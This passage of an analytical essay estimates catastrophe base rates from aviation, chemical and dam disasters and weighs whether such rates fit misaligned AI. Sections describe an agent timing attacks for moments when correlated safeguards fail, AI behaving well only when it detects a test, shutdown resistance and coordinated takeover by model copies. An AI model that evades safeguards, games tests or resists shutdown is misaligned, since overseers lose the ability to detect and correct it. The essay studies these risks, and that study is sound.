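On 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the final report on the Air India 171 crash was two to three weeks away. The report had already missed an October deadline (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). Until investigators explain the switch movements, accident counts should list the crash as unresolved and give totals with and without it.

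### The sabotage account of Bhopal

Chemical companies sometimes have an incentive to blame a deliberate act, unlike governments that resist a finding of pilot suicide. Union Carbide blamed the Bhopal gas leak on sabotage, which would shift much of the responsibility away from the company. After an investigation for Union Carbide, Ashok Kalelkar of the consultancy Arthur D. Little argued in a 1988 paper that a disgruntled worker removed a pressure gauge from the tank, attached a hose and ran in water. He argued that the worker probably meant to spoil the chemical, not to kill anyone.

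The main rival explanation is that water leaked in while workers were washing pipes some distance away. Kalelkar objected that the water would have had to pass several closed valves and fill a long stretch of pipe, which investigators later found dry. He also took altered logs as evidence that workers on the shift had covered up what they knew.

Critics answer that valves at the badly maintained plant leaked, and that nobody had inserted the metal disc meant to seal the pipe during washing. They also distrust the investigation because Union Carbide paid for it while facing enormous claims. The company said it knew who the worker was but never proved its case at trial. It settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

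Kalelkar's physical objections deserve an answer, but even if he was right, sabotage explains only how the water got into the tank. The worker he described had not switched off the tank's cooling or taken the flare out of service. By Kalelkar's account, the worker also intended only minor damage, and the state of the plant helped turn it into a disaster. Bhopal would then be partly a deliberate act and partly an accident. Excluding it as sabotage would remove the deadliest chemical disaster on record from the base rate, along with the evidence about the broken safeguards.

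### Dams as targets

The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed on 6 June 2023, while Russian forces controlled it. Ukraine accused them of blowing it up, and Russia blamed Ukrainian attacks. Norwegian seismologists detected signs of an explosion at about the time of the collapse, and engineers consulted by the New York Times thought the most likely cause was an explosive charge inside the dam's concrete base. The evidence favours an explosion from inside, though some experts considered a structural failure possible because earlier fighting had damaged the dam and the reservoir was unusually high. Official death counts were in the dozens, but the Associated Press later found that hundreds had probably died in one occupied town alone.

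The failure rate of dams in peacetime is no guide to the risk of a deliberate attack. Engineers estimate how often a large flood will arrive, but an attacker can choose a day when the reservoir is full. British bombers did this in May 1943, when they breached the Möhne dam in Germany and killed more than a thousand people. The Germans had hung nets in the water to stop torpedoes, so the British designed a bomb that skipped across the surface and over the nets.

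In the worst case, Chinese Nationalist troops breached the dikes of the Yellow River in June 1938 to slow the Japanese army. Most estimates of the deaths, including those from famine and disease, are in the hundreds of thousands. Dikes are not dams, and the toll is very uncertain, but this one military decision may have killed several times as many people as half a century of large dam failures in Evans and Rana's data.

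### Accidents became rarer, deliberate crashes did not

By Bloomberg's count, accidents on Western-built jets killed 5,005 people between 2001 and 2010 and 1,858 in the following decade. Deaths in crashes that pilots caused deliberately rose from zero to 422. That contrast is misleading because no pilot on either list deliberately crashed an airliner between 2000 and 2012, but several had done so in the 1990s.

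Splitting the period by number of flights gives a fairer comparison. By Airbus' figures, roughly half of all jet flights between 1982 and 2022 took place before 2008. Pilots deliberately crashed four airliners in the first half and three in the second, or four counting Malaysia Airlines 370. The rate per flight therefore seems to have stayed about the same, although Jenkins and Butterworth describe the trend as upward.

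A passenger's average risk of dying was about six times lower in the second half, judging by Barnett and Reig Torra's results. If deliberate crashes had become rarer at the same pace, the chance of at least three of the seven falling in the second half would have been about 6%, or about 2% if Malaysia Airlines 370 is included. Deliberate crashes probably didn't become rarer as fast as accidents did, though there are too few cases to rule out a modest decline.

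Attacks by outsiders did decline. Jenkins and Butterworth count 91 attempts to hijack, bomb or storm an airliner since September 2001, with 427 deaths among passengers and crew. Three events caused nearly all of these deaths: an arson attack in China, a pair of bombings in Russia and the bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt. In economically advanced countries there were 15 attempts and no deaths. Jenkins and Butterworth credit screening, explosives detection, armoured doors and passengers who fight back. Safeguards can therefore work against people who mean harm, at least when those people are outsiders. A pilot who wants to crash already has the controls and doesn't need to smuggle anything past security.

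Deliberate acts may also inspire imitators, which accidents presumably do much less often. Vuorio and colleagues found that pilot suicides made up 6 of 1,861 fatal accidents in the United States in the five years before 11 September 2001, and 4 of 337 in the year after. That is 3.7 times the earlier share, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 13. Three of the four crashes happened within two days in January 2002, almost four months after the attacks. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* (Laukkala, Vuorio and colleagues, 2018) found 3 suicides among 454 fatal accidents in the two years after that crash and 6 among 1,292 in the five years before. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the evidence for imitation is weak.

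### How rare they remain

Even by the longest list's count, a passenger who takes a thousand flights in a lifetime has only about a 1 in 125,000 chance of being on one that a pilot deliberately crashes. Deliberate acts account for a growing share of deaths mostly because accidents have become rarer, and that share would keep growing if accidents became rarer still.

Few of the pilots who could deliberately crash an airliner ever try. In a survey that Pasha and Stokes describe, 4.1% of 1,837 pilots had recently thought about harming themselves or being better off dead. If the world had 300,000 airline pilots, about 12,000 would have such thoughts at any one time. Deliberate crashes happen about once in five years. Screening out everyone with these thoughts would ground thousands of pilots who pose no danger to passengers, and would encourage others to hide their illness. In 2015, a panel advising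 the FAA found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes.

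## Priors for AI catastrophe built from past technologies

Few people have tried to turn the history of technology into a probability that AI causes a catastrophe. When Zach Freitas-Groff collected his priors for superhuman AI in 2023, he knew of no earlier attempt. His collection treats past technologies as inventions that might have ended humanity and as products with defects, but it doesn't use accident rates for airliners, reactors or dams.

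### Inventions that might have ended humanity

Freitas-Groff took his list of threatening inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Since none of them caused extinction, the 0.5 formula reduces to 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of trials. He counted trials by invention and by category. For a third count, shown in the last row below, he checked what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past. The values of n follow from his fifty-year estimates.

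| What counts as a trial | n | His estimate | With a uniform prior | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct category of them | 9 | 5.0% | 9% | 40% |
| Inventions inferred from today's share | about 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

Using a uniform prior roughly doubles each estimate, while changing the counting method changes it tenfold. The upper bounds are high because even a 40% risk per category would leave a 1% chance of surviving all nine categories.

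His ten-year figures show that these estimates depend on little except n, the number of inventions. At a constant annual rate, the risk over fifty years should be nearly five times the risk over ten, but his per-invention estimates are 0.61% for fifty years and 0.54% for ten. They differ only because the ten-year estimate includes ten more inventions (91 in total), which are presumably less than fifty years old.

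The formula also assumes that every invention on the list carried the same risk. Surviving inventions that could never have killed everyone is no evidence about one that could. If only three of the 81 were physically capable of killing everyone, the formula gives 12.5%, about twenty times the estimate in the first row. Freitas-Groff's suggestion to treat the result as an upper limit holds only if the inventions on the list were about as dangerous as superhuman AI.

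### Faulty products, AI incidents and new species

Product defects give an even wider spread. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill someone. Drug companies withdrew about 1.4% of new American drugs from one decade over safety problems. At the other extreme, Freitas-Groff multiplies the share of meat that producers recall by an assumed one-in-a-million chance of death, which gives 2 in 10 billion. The average is 2.3%, but it means little because the estimates cover outcomes as different as a car recall and a death from recalled meat. He considers this class one of the two least informative.

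He thinks the record of AI itself is even less useful for estimating extinction. He took deaths from the AI Incident Database, fitted several distributions and asked how often each would produce an incident that killed 8 billion people. Normal and lognormal curves gave practically zero. Power laws gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and there were at most a few dozen deadly incidents to fit them to. (His summary lists 0.10% as the highest fifty-year risk, but this seems to be the ten-year figure. A risk of 1 in 9,600 a year comes to about 0.5% over fifty years.)

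Freitas-Groff gives much more weight to a non-technological comparison, the arrival of a more intelligent species. About half of very large animal species died out after humans reached them, so the prior is 50% if the reference class is humans alone. Other great apes have caused no known extinctions, so averaging over all eight great ape species lowers the prior to about 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

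His overall range for the probability of human extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Its average is 4% using an ordinary mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimates, or 0.03% using a geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. For two estimates of 10% and 0.01%, the ordinary mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.3%. Neither method is clearly right, and the choice between them affects the result more than most of the data does.

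His priors for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, to lie between this range and his range for extinction. But he bases some of the resource figures on the assets of governments and corporations, which people still run. People could likewise stay in control if AI held a large share of the economy, as long as they could still tell the AI what to do.

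### What past catastrophes had in common

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started from past catastrophes instead of inventions. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Events ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as common, so he puts the yearly chance of one that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2%, or 5% over 25 years.

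Every event that passed the 1% threshold was a war, famine or epidemic. Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but they killed far fewer people. Even the highest estimate for the Banqiao dam failure, 230,000 deaths, was less than 0.01% of the world's population at the time. He concludes that a technology's newness alone cannot raise its risk far above the base rate. A forecaster should ask whether the technology shares features with the things that did cause catastrophes.

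Steinhardt finds three main groups of causes: very large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI fits the last two well, because it can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train it to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. He therefore adds 10% to the 5% base rate for the next 25 years.

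The extra 10% is Steinhardt's personal judgment rather than a calculation from the list. Choosing features after seeing which events were worst also makes it easy to find a match. Computer worms copy themselves, yet they have spread for decades without killing many people. Steinhardt would reply that worms don't adapt or coordinate, and that almost no technology combines these abilities. He also grants that the harmless record of other technologies should lower the estimate for AI. His approach still seems better than counting inventions, because it gives a reason to treat AI differently from, say, the telegraph, and people can debate that reason.

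Calendar years may be the wrong measure of exposure. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. If catastrophes depended on economic growth, they should be much more common per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt doubts that the data show this, because catastrophes have been unusually rare since about 1960.

### Nobody records an extinction

No one would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone, so the number of past human extinctions will always be zero, however dangerous earlier inventions were. Freitas-Groff mentions this only in passing, when discussing asteroids and other known threats, but it also affects estimates based on inventions.

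Suppose there are two equally likely cases, a safe one in which each of the 81 inventions carried a 0.1% chance of extinction and a dangerous one in which each carried a 5% chance. Humanity would survive all 81 with a probability of 92% in the safe case and 1.6% in the dangerous one. Ordinary Bayesian updating on humanity's survival then cuts the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 1.7%. But anyone who looks at the record is certain to find that humanity survived. If this means survival is no evidence about the risk, the probability stays at 50%.

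Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right, and those who favour ordinary updating often use the example of a firing squad. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if a thousand planets had safe inventions and a thousand had dangerous ones, people would survive on about 922 of the first and 16 of the second, so a survivor picked at random would almost certainly live on a planet with safe inventions.

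This reply is persuasive, but it treats us as a random draw from all possible survivors, which not everyone accepts. If the two calculations get equal weight, the probability of the dangerous case is about 26%. That is a large reduction from 50%, but much smaller than the formula implies.

Survivorship bias is much less of a problem for disasters short of human extinction. If an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it, so Steinhardt's finding that no technological accident has come close to that toll is real evidence. People could also survive permanently losing control of their future to a machine, so the fact that this has never happened is evidence too. Neither fact helps much in estimating the risk from a technology that does little harm until it suddenly does an enormous amount.

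### The case against any number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class and that there is no theory from which to calculate the risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has similar data or theory for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

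The remaining option is to rely on people who have forecast other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that someone can estimate very small probabilities, because exaggerating them hardly affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably which one is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

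They suspect that the estimates are also too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values has a reason to report a high one. But this incentive disappears for extinction, because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score.

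Their political argument is that a government should not restrict people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is sound, because a government that leaves AI unrestricted is also relying on an assumption about the level of risk, even if it never states one.

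Another reader strengthened the essay's case by comparing AI with asteroids. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no clear equivalent of this no-effort scenario, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. Two people with very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe might therefore agree about the danger and disagree only about how well others will respond to it.

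The economics writer Tim Harford is similarly sceptical. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he suggests that people who find the issue too complicated make up a number. His example is Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The complaint is fair when someone offers a number without reasons, but Freitas-Groff's estimates at least come with a method that others can check and reject.

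### Forecasters and the speed of AI

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, and a quarter of them gave at least 12%. The participants tried hard to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

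A natural argument for a low estimate is that no new technology has ever caused human extinction. The superforecasters' median is close to the 0.61% that Freitas-Groff got by counting each invention separately, though nothing suggests that the forecasters did the same calculation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation and included no quantitative models of how powerful AI might turn out badly.

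More recent estimates are not much more precise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. These figures imply a steady risk of a little under 0.1% a year, which doesn't rise as AI becomes more capable or fall as developers gain experience. The institute now also publishes forecasts from a group of AI models. Their accuracy on ordinary questions approaches that of superforecasters, but their estimates of catastrophe are as hard to check as anyone else's.

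Forecasters' predictions about AI progress are easier to check, and many were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of them and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September.

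Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best result was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet.

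Todd's early forecasts of AI progress were often too slow, partly because he was unsure which reference class to use. Progress sped up around 2024, and he didn't know whether to expect the faster pace to continue or the older trend to return, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. This is some evidence that people who rely on long-run averages will underestimate a technology that is changing quickly.

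The error Todd measured has limited bearing on catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe by some date combines the probability that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then with the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. A forecaster who put these at 40% and 5% for 2050 would estimate a total risk of 2%. If faster progress raised the first probability to 90%, the total would rise to 4.5%. Correcting the error could therefore roughly double this forecaster's estimate, but benchmark results cannot correct the 5%. Separately, faster progress might leave less time for safety work, which would be a reason to raise the 5%. The correction would probably be smaller for a date as distant as 2100, because forecasters may already have expected powerful AI by then.

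### Accident rates as targets

Some researchers use figures from aviation and nuclear power to decide how much risk from AI to accept, rather than to estimate how large the risk is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

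These limits are poor base rates because they don't measure how often accidents happen. Reactor designers in the United States must show an expected core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. The four core melts that Rose and Sweeting counted imply a worldwide rate about 2.7 times that limit, or about twice the limit if one includes the years since their count, which have had no core melts.

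*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the American reactor limit and proposes that AI developers should likewise have to prove that their risks are acceptably low. It suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, possibly leading to extinction. The paper stresses that this number is only an illustration, but any serious version would have to solve two problems with it.

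The figure of 1 in 100,000 has no unit of exposure. If it applied to the whole industry each year, the total risk over fifty years would be 0.05%. If it applied to each new model and companies released a hundred a year, the total over the same period would be about 5%.

The limit is also only ten times stricter than the one for reactors, although the harm could be vastly greater. If a core melt killed 1,000 people, which is more than most would, a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year would mean 0.1 expected deaths a year. To match that, an event that killed 8 billion people could have a probability of at most 1 in 80 billion per year. AI's benefits might justify accepting more risk than this, but then the limit would have to come from weighing those benefits and not from the nuclear industry.

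Nobody could check such a limit by counting catastrophes, because by the 3/n rule, confirming 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without one. Developers would have to calculate the risk instead, as nuclear engineers do, but with far less knowledge of how their systems fail. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare and novel events tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, and they recommend wide safety margins.

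In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. They want companies to use a limit on risk to help choose which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then to test for those capabilities. They fear that a strict numerical limit on risk would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The maker of the Therac-25 did something similar when it told hospitals that its machine had become 100,000 times safer.

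Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk numerically. They want a public authority to set a maximum failure probability for a given range of conditions, and independent statistical tests to check whether each system meets it. This could work for something like automatic braking, where a failure is easy to recognise and testers can repeat the situation thousands of times. The tests measure only a system's own errors under random disturbances and leave out deliberate attacks.

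Levy and Perl base their confidence on aviation, where they say no airliner has crashed because software certified under the industry's main standard failed. That can be true only if they don't count the 737 MAX's flight-control software as having failed in either crash. A limit on failures offers little protection when a program correctly follows a wrong specification.

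## Whether accident rates fit a system that pursues goals

Many people conclude that accident rates are weak evidence about misaligned AI, because such a system could do harm by succeeding at the wrong thing. They argue that parts fail more or less at random, whereas a system with a goal searches for whatever achieves it, and that competence makes a part safer but a misaligned system more dangerous. They also argue that engineers learn only from failures they survive, and that AI designs change faster than anyone gains experience with them. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

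### Random faults and deliberate search

Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that people who plan attacks can change their plans in response to risk estimates. A pump, by contrast, is no more likely to break because an analyst has rated it reliable. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist learns the ranking. He avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work and the top two because the defenders will be ready, so the attacks rated most likely never happen.

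Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a defender can protect one of two cities heavily or both lightly. An attack on city A would succeed 30% of the time and one on city B 60%, so a defender using a conventional analysis would expect an attack on B and protect only B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Protecting both cities then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B.

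Similarly, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that analysts can't calculate an AI system's risk from the failure rates of its parts, because the system can discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody has listed. They would keep probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) but have analysts estimate orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities.

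Rios and Rios Insua note that some analysts reject this criticism of PSA and defend event trees even for terrorism. A more important limitation of the criticism is that Brown and Cox take the attacker's existence for granted. With AI, the main uncertainty is whether there will be a system that searches for ways around its safeguards. If there is one, the claim about search is right, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely such a system is.

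### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a catastrophe, and each fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. That cause alone defeats all three once in a thousand. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is

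βp + ((1 − β)p)³

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% share makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely.

It therefore matters greatly how much AI safeguards have in common. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which such techniques could fail, and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. That comparison is theoretical, but shared failures have also been tested experimentally in software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.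 According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. The paper also reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

The discussion so far has assumed that safeguards fail by chance. If an agent can wait for them all to fail at once, the probability of joint failure determines how long it waits. Suppose each of three safeguards is down 1% of the time, at random and independently of the others, and its state can change every minute. An agent that can see all three will wait about a million minutes on average, or just under two years, for all of them to be down. If a tenth of each safeguard's outages come from a cause that disables all three, the average wait falls to about 17 hours. A permanent weakness is worse,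 because the agent only has to find it once. Nobody can assume that safeguards will fail independently against such an agent, because it chooses moments and methods that defeat them all together.

The agent's advantage depends on seeing the gaps in the safeguards and being able to keep trying. If it has to guess, and people notice its first failed attempt and shut it down, its chance of success is one in a million. Hiding the state of the safeguards and catching failed attempts could therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defences for AI but doubts that they are sufficient on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

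### Skill combined with a wrong aim

More capable AI systems also make fewer mistakes, so a system with the right aim becomes safer as it improves. Competence is dangerous only when the aim is wrong, and the risk is roughly the chance that a system acts on a wrong aim multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Greater competence therefore raises the risk only if developers' control over the system's aims improves more slowly. Suppose a new model is ten times as likely to succeed as the last one. The risk is five times as high if developers have halved the chance of a wrong aim, but half as high if they have cut that chance twentyfold.

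A competent system can also make the evidence about its aims unreliable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that planes and nuclear plants never try to look safer than they are, whereas a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might. As a simple precedent, he mentions the computer scientist Charles Ofria's attempt to keep simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. When Ofria varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to hold back at random, so some still passed.

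These organisms had no plans or intentions. The tests selected whichever ones passed. AI training also selects for behavior that scores well, so a good test record could likewise reflect selection for passing tests, particularly if the system can tell when it is being tested. Aircraft crash records don't have this weakness because an aircraft can't change its behavior in response to being monitored.

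### Failures people can learn from

Engineers often find out what they missed only when something breaks. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. The laboratory then reassessed the danger and changed its safeguards.

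Carlsmith thinks there is much less room for trial and error with AI that seeks power. He considers an escaped virus, which can spread and become harder to contain, a better comparison than a crashed plane, which does no further harm.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) stresses that nobody can learn from a final catastrophe. Developers can learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, but those lessons help only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. A system with wrong aims that behaves well until it is strong enough to achieve them would provide no warning. Still, some such systems would probably misjudge their chances, act too early and get caught. Grey and Segerie's point therefore matters most if AI becomes powerful suddenly, and less if many moderately capable systems come first.

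### Experience with models that no longer matter

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's earlier data, put the growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. Epoch AI also finds a clear acceleration in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, but cautions that it may be smaller on tasks whose results are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

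AI developers have plenty of experience in the ordinary sense, because people use their models an enormous number of times. Suppose a model completes a million one-hour tasks without a disaster. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the risk of disaster of 3 in a million per task. A year later, at the rate of progress METR measured, new models handle ten-hour tasks. If the risk is proportional to the length of the task, the bound rises to 30 in a million. But if ten-hour tasks let a model do something it couldn't do before, such as planning and carrying out an intrusion, the old record gives no bound.

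This seems the best supported of the four claims, and it applies to ordinary malfunctions as well as wrong goals. It is a stronger objection to using recent airliner accident rates than to using rates from a technology's early years, when designs also changed quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI like earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents, not to nuclear weapons. A country that regulates nuclear power badly suffers most of the harm itself, so it has good reason to be careful. The comparison is fair for major disasters, but it depends on the harm staying local, which people who fear a global catastrophe dispute.

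Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bad systems to fail long before anyone gives them power. If a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the company will shut it down and redesign it. This argument is convincing for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less so for one that understands them and behaves well only when it expects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on security measures outside the model. These are real advantages, but they shrink the more the defences share weaknesses.

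Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled it. But a risk that might be zero still needs an estimate until the research is done. Someone who is 80% sure that the risk is zero, and would otherwise put it at 10%, should also plan for a 2% risk.

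Critics reject other steps in the argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that controlling AI is enough without aligning it and that governments can set speculative risks aside. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still not belong in the same category as earlier ones.

### What "The Hot Mess of AI" measured

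The main experimental evidence that AI failures will resemble accidents comes from Hägele and colleagues. They gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the same tasks at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They then calculated what they call error incoherence:

variance / (bias² + variance)

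The result is 0 if a model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors are completely inconsistent.

On every kind of task, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

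Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. If that pattern holds for future AI, developers may get a system's aims right before it can pursue any aim dependably. In a summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a goal its developers trained into it by mistake.

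### Objections to the measurements

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence doesn't account for the size of the total error. A model that almost never errs would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were inconsistent, but it could still be very capable of pursuing a goal. RobertM also reads the experiments on model size as mostly showing that larger models' errors are at least as consistent as smaller models' errors.

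One of the researchers conceded in reply that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The team then revised its summary. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, defended the paper, saying that the effect of model size is complicated but the effect of task length is very robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even that result, because a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models.

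The measure is also unsuited to misbehavior that is rare but deliberate. Suppose a test scores a run as 1 if the model tries to escape its developers' control and 0 if it doesn't, and the model tries in 1% of runs. The mean squared error is 0.01, made up of a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099. Error incoherence is therefore 99%, even if every attempt follows a careful plan. For any yes-or-no misbehavior with probability p, the measure equals 1 − p, so it shows only how rare the misbehavior is.

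Inconsistency between runs can still make a catastrophe less likely. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a wrong goal is less dangerous if it varies between copies of a model and over time. If a takeover needed 20 copies to misbehave, and each had an independent 80% chance of misbehaving, all 20 would do so about 1% of the time. At 30% each, this would practically never happen. But the copies may not be independent, since they can respond to the same trigger or read one another's messages.

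### Signs of both kinds of failure

Recent tests support both readings. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models trained further on a narrow task contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly, which fits the hot mess picture. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after such training, and reports that common remedies can hide the misbehavior so that it appears only in certain contexts. Dung and Mai also cite evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown, but consider it unclear whether current training will make this a lasting problem.

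In Anthropic's simulated repeats of its worst break-in, the older model caused serious harm in 80% of runs and the two newer ones in 30%. By the formula above, error incoherence would be 20% for the older model and 70% for the newer ones, so the newer models' failures would count as more accidental just because they were less frequent. A model could persistently pursue its assigned task by harmful means in one run and do no harm in another. Today's models can evidently act with purpose for a while, but there is much less evidence that they hold a wrong aim of their own across many runs.

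### Splitting the risk in two

If AI can fail in both ways, a forecaster could use accident rates for malfunctions and a separate estimate for goal-directed harm. Let m be the chance that a malfunction causes a global catastrophe over some period, q the chance that a capable AI system acts on a wrong aim, and s the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If the two parts are independent, the total risk is

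1 − (1 − m)(1 − qs)

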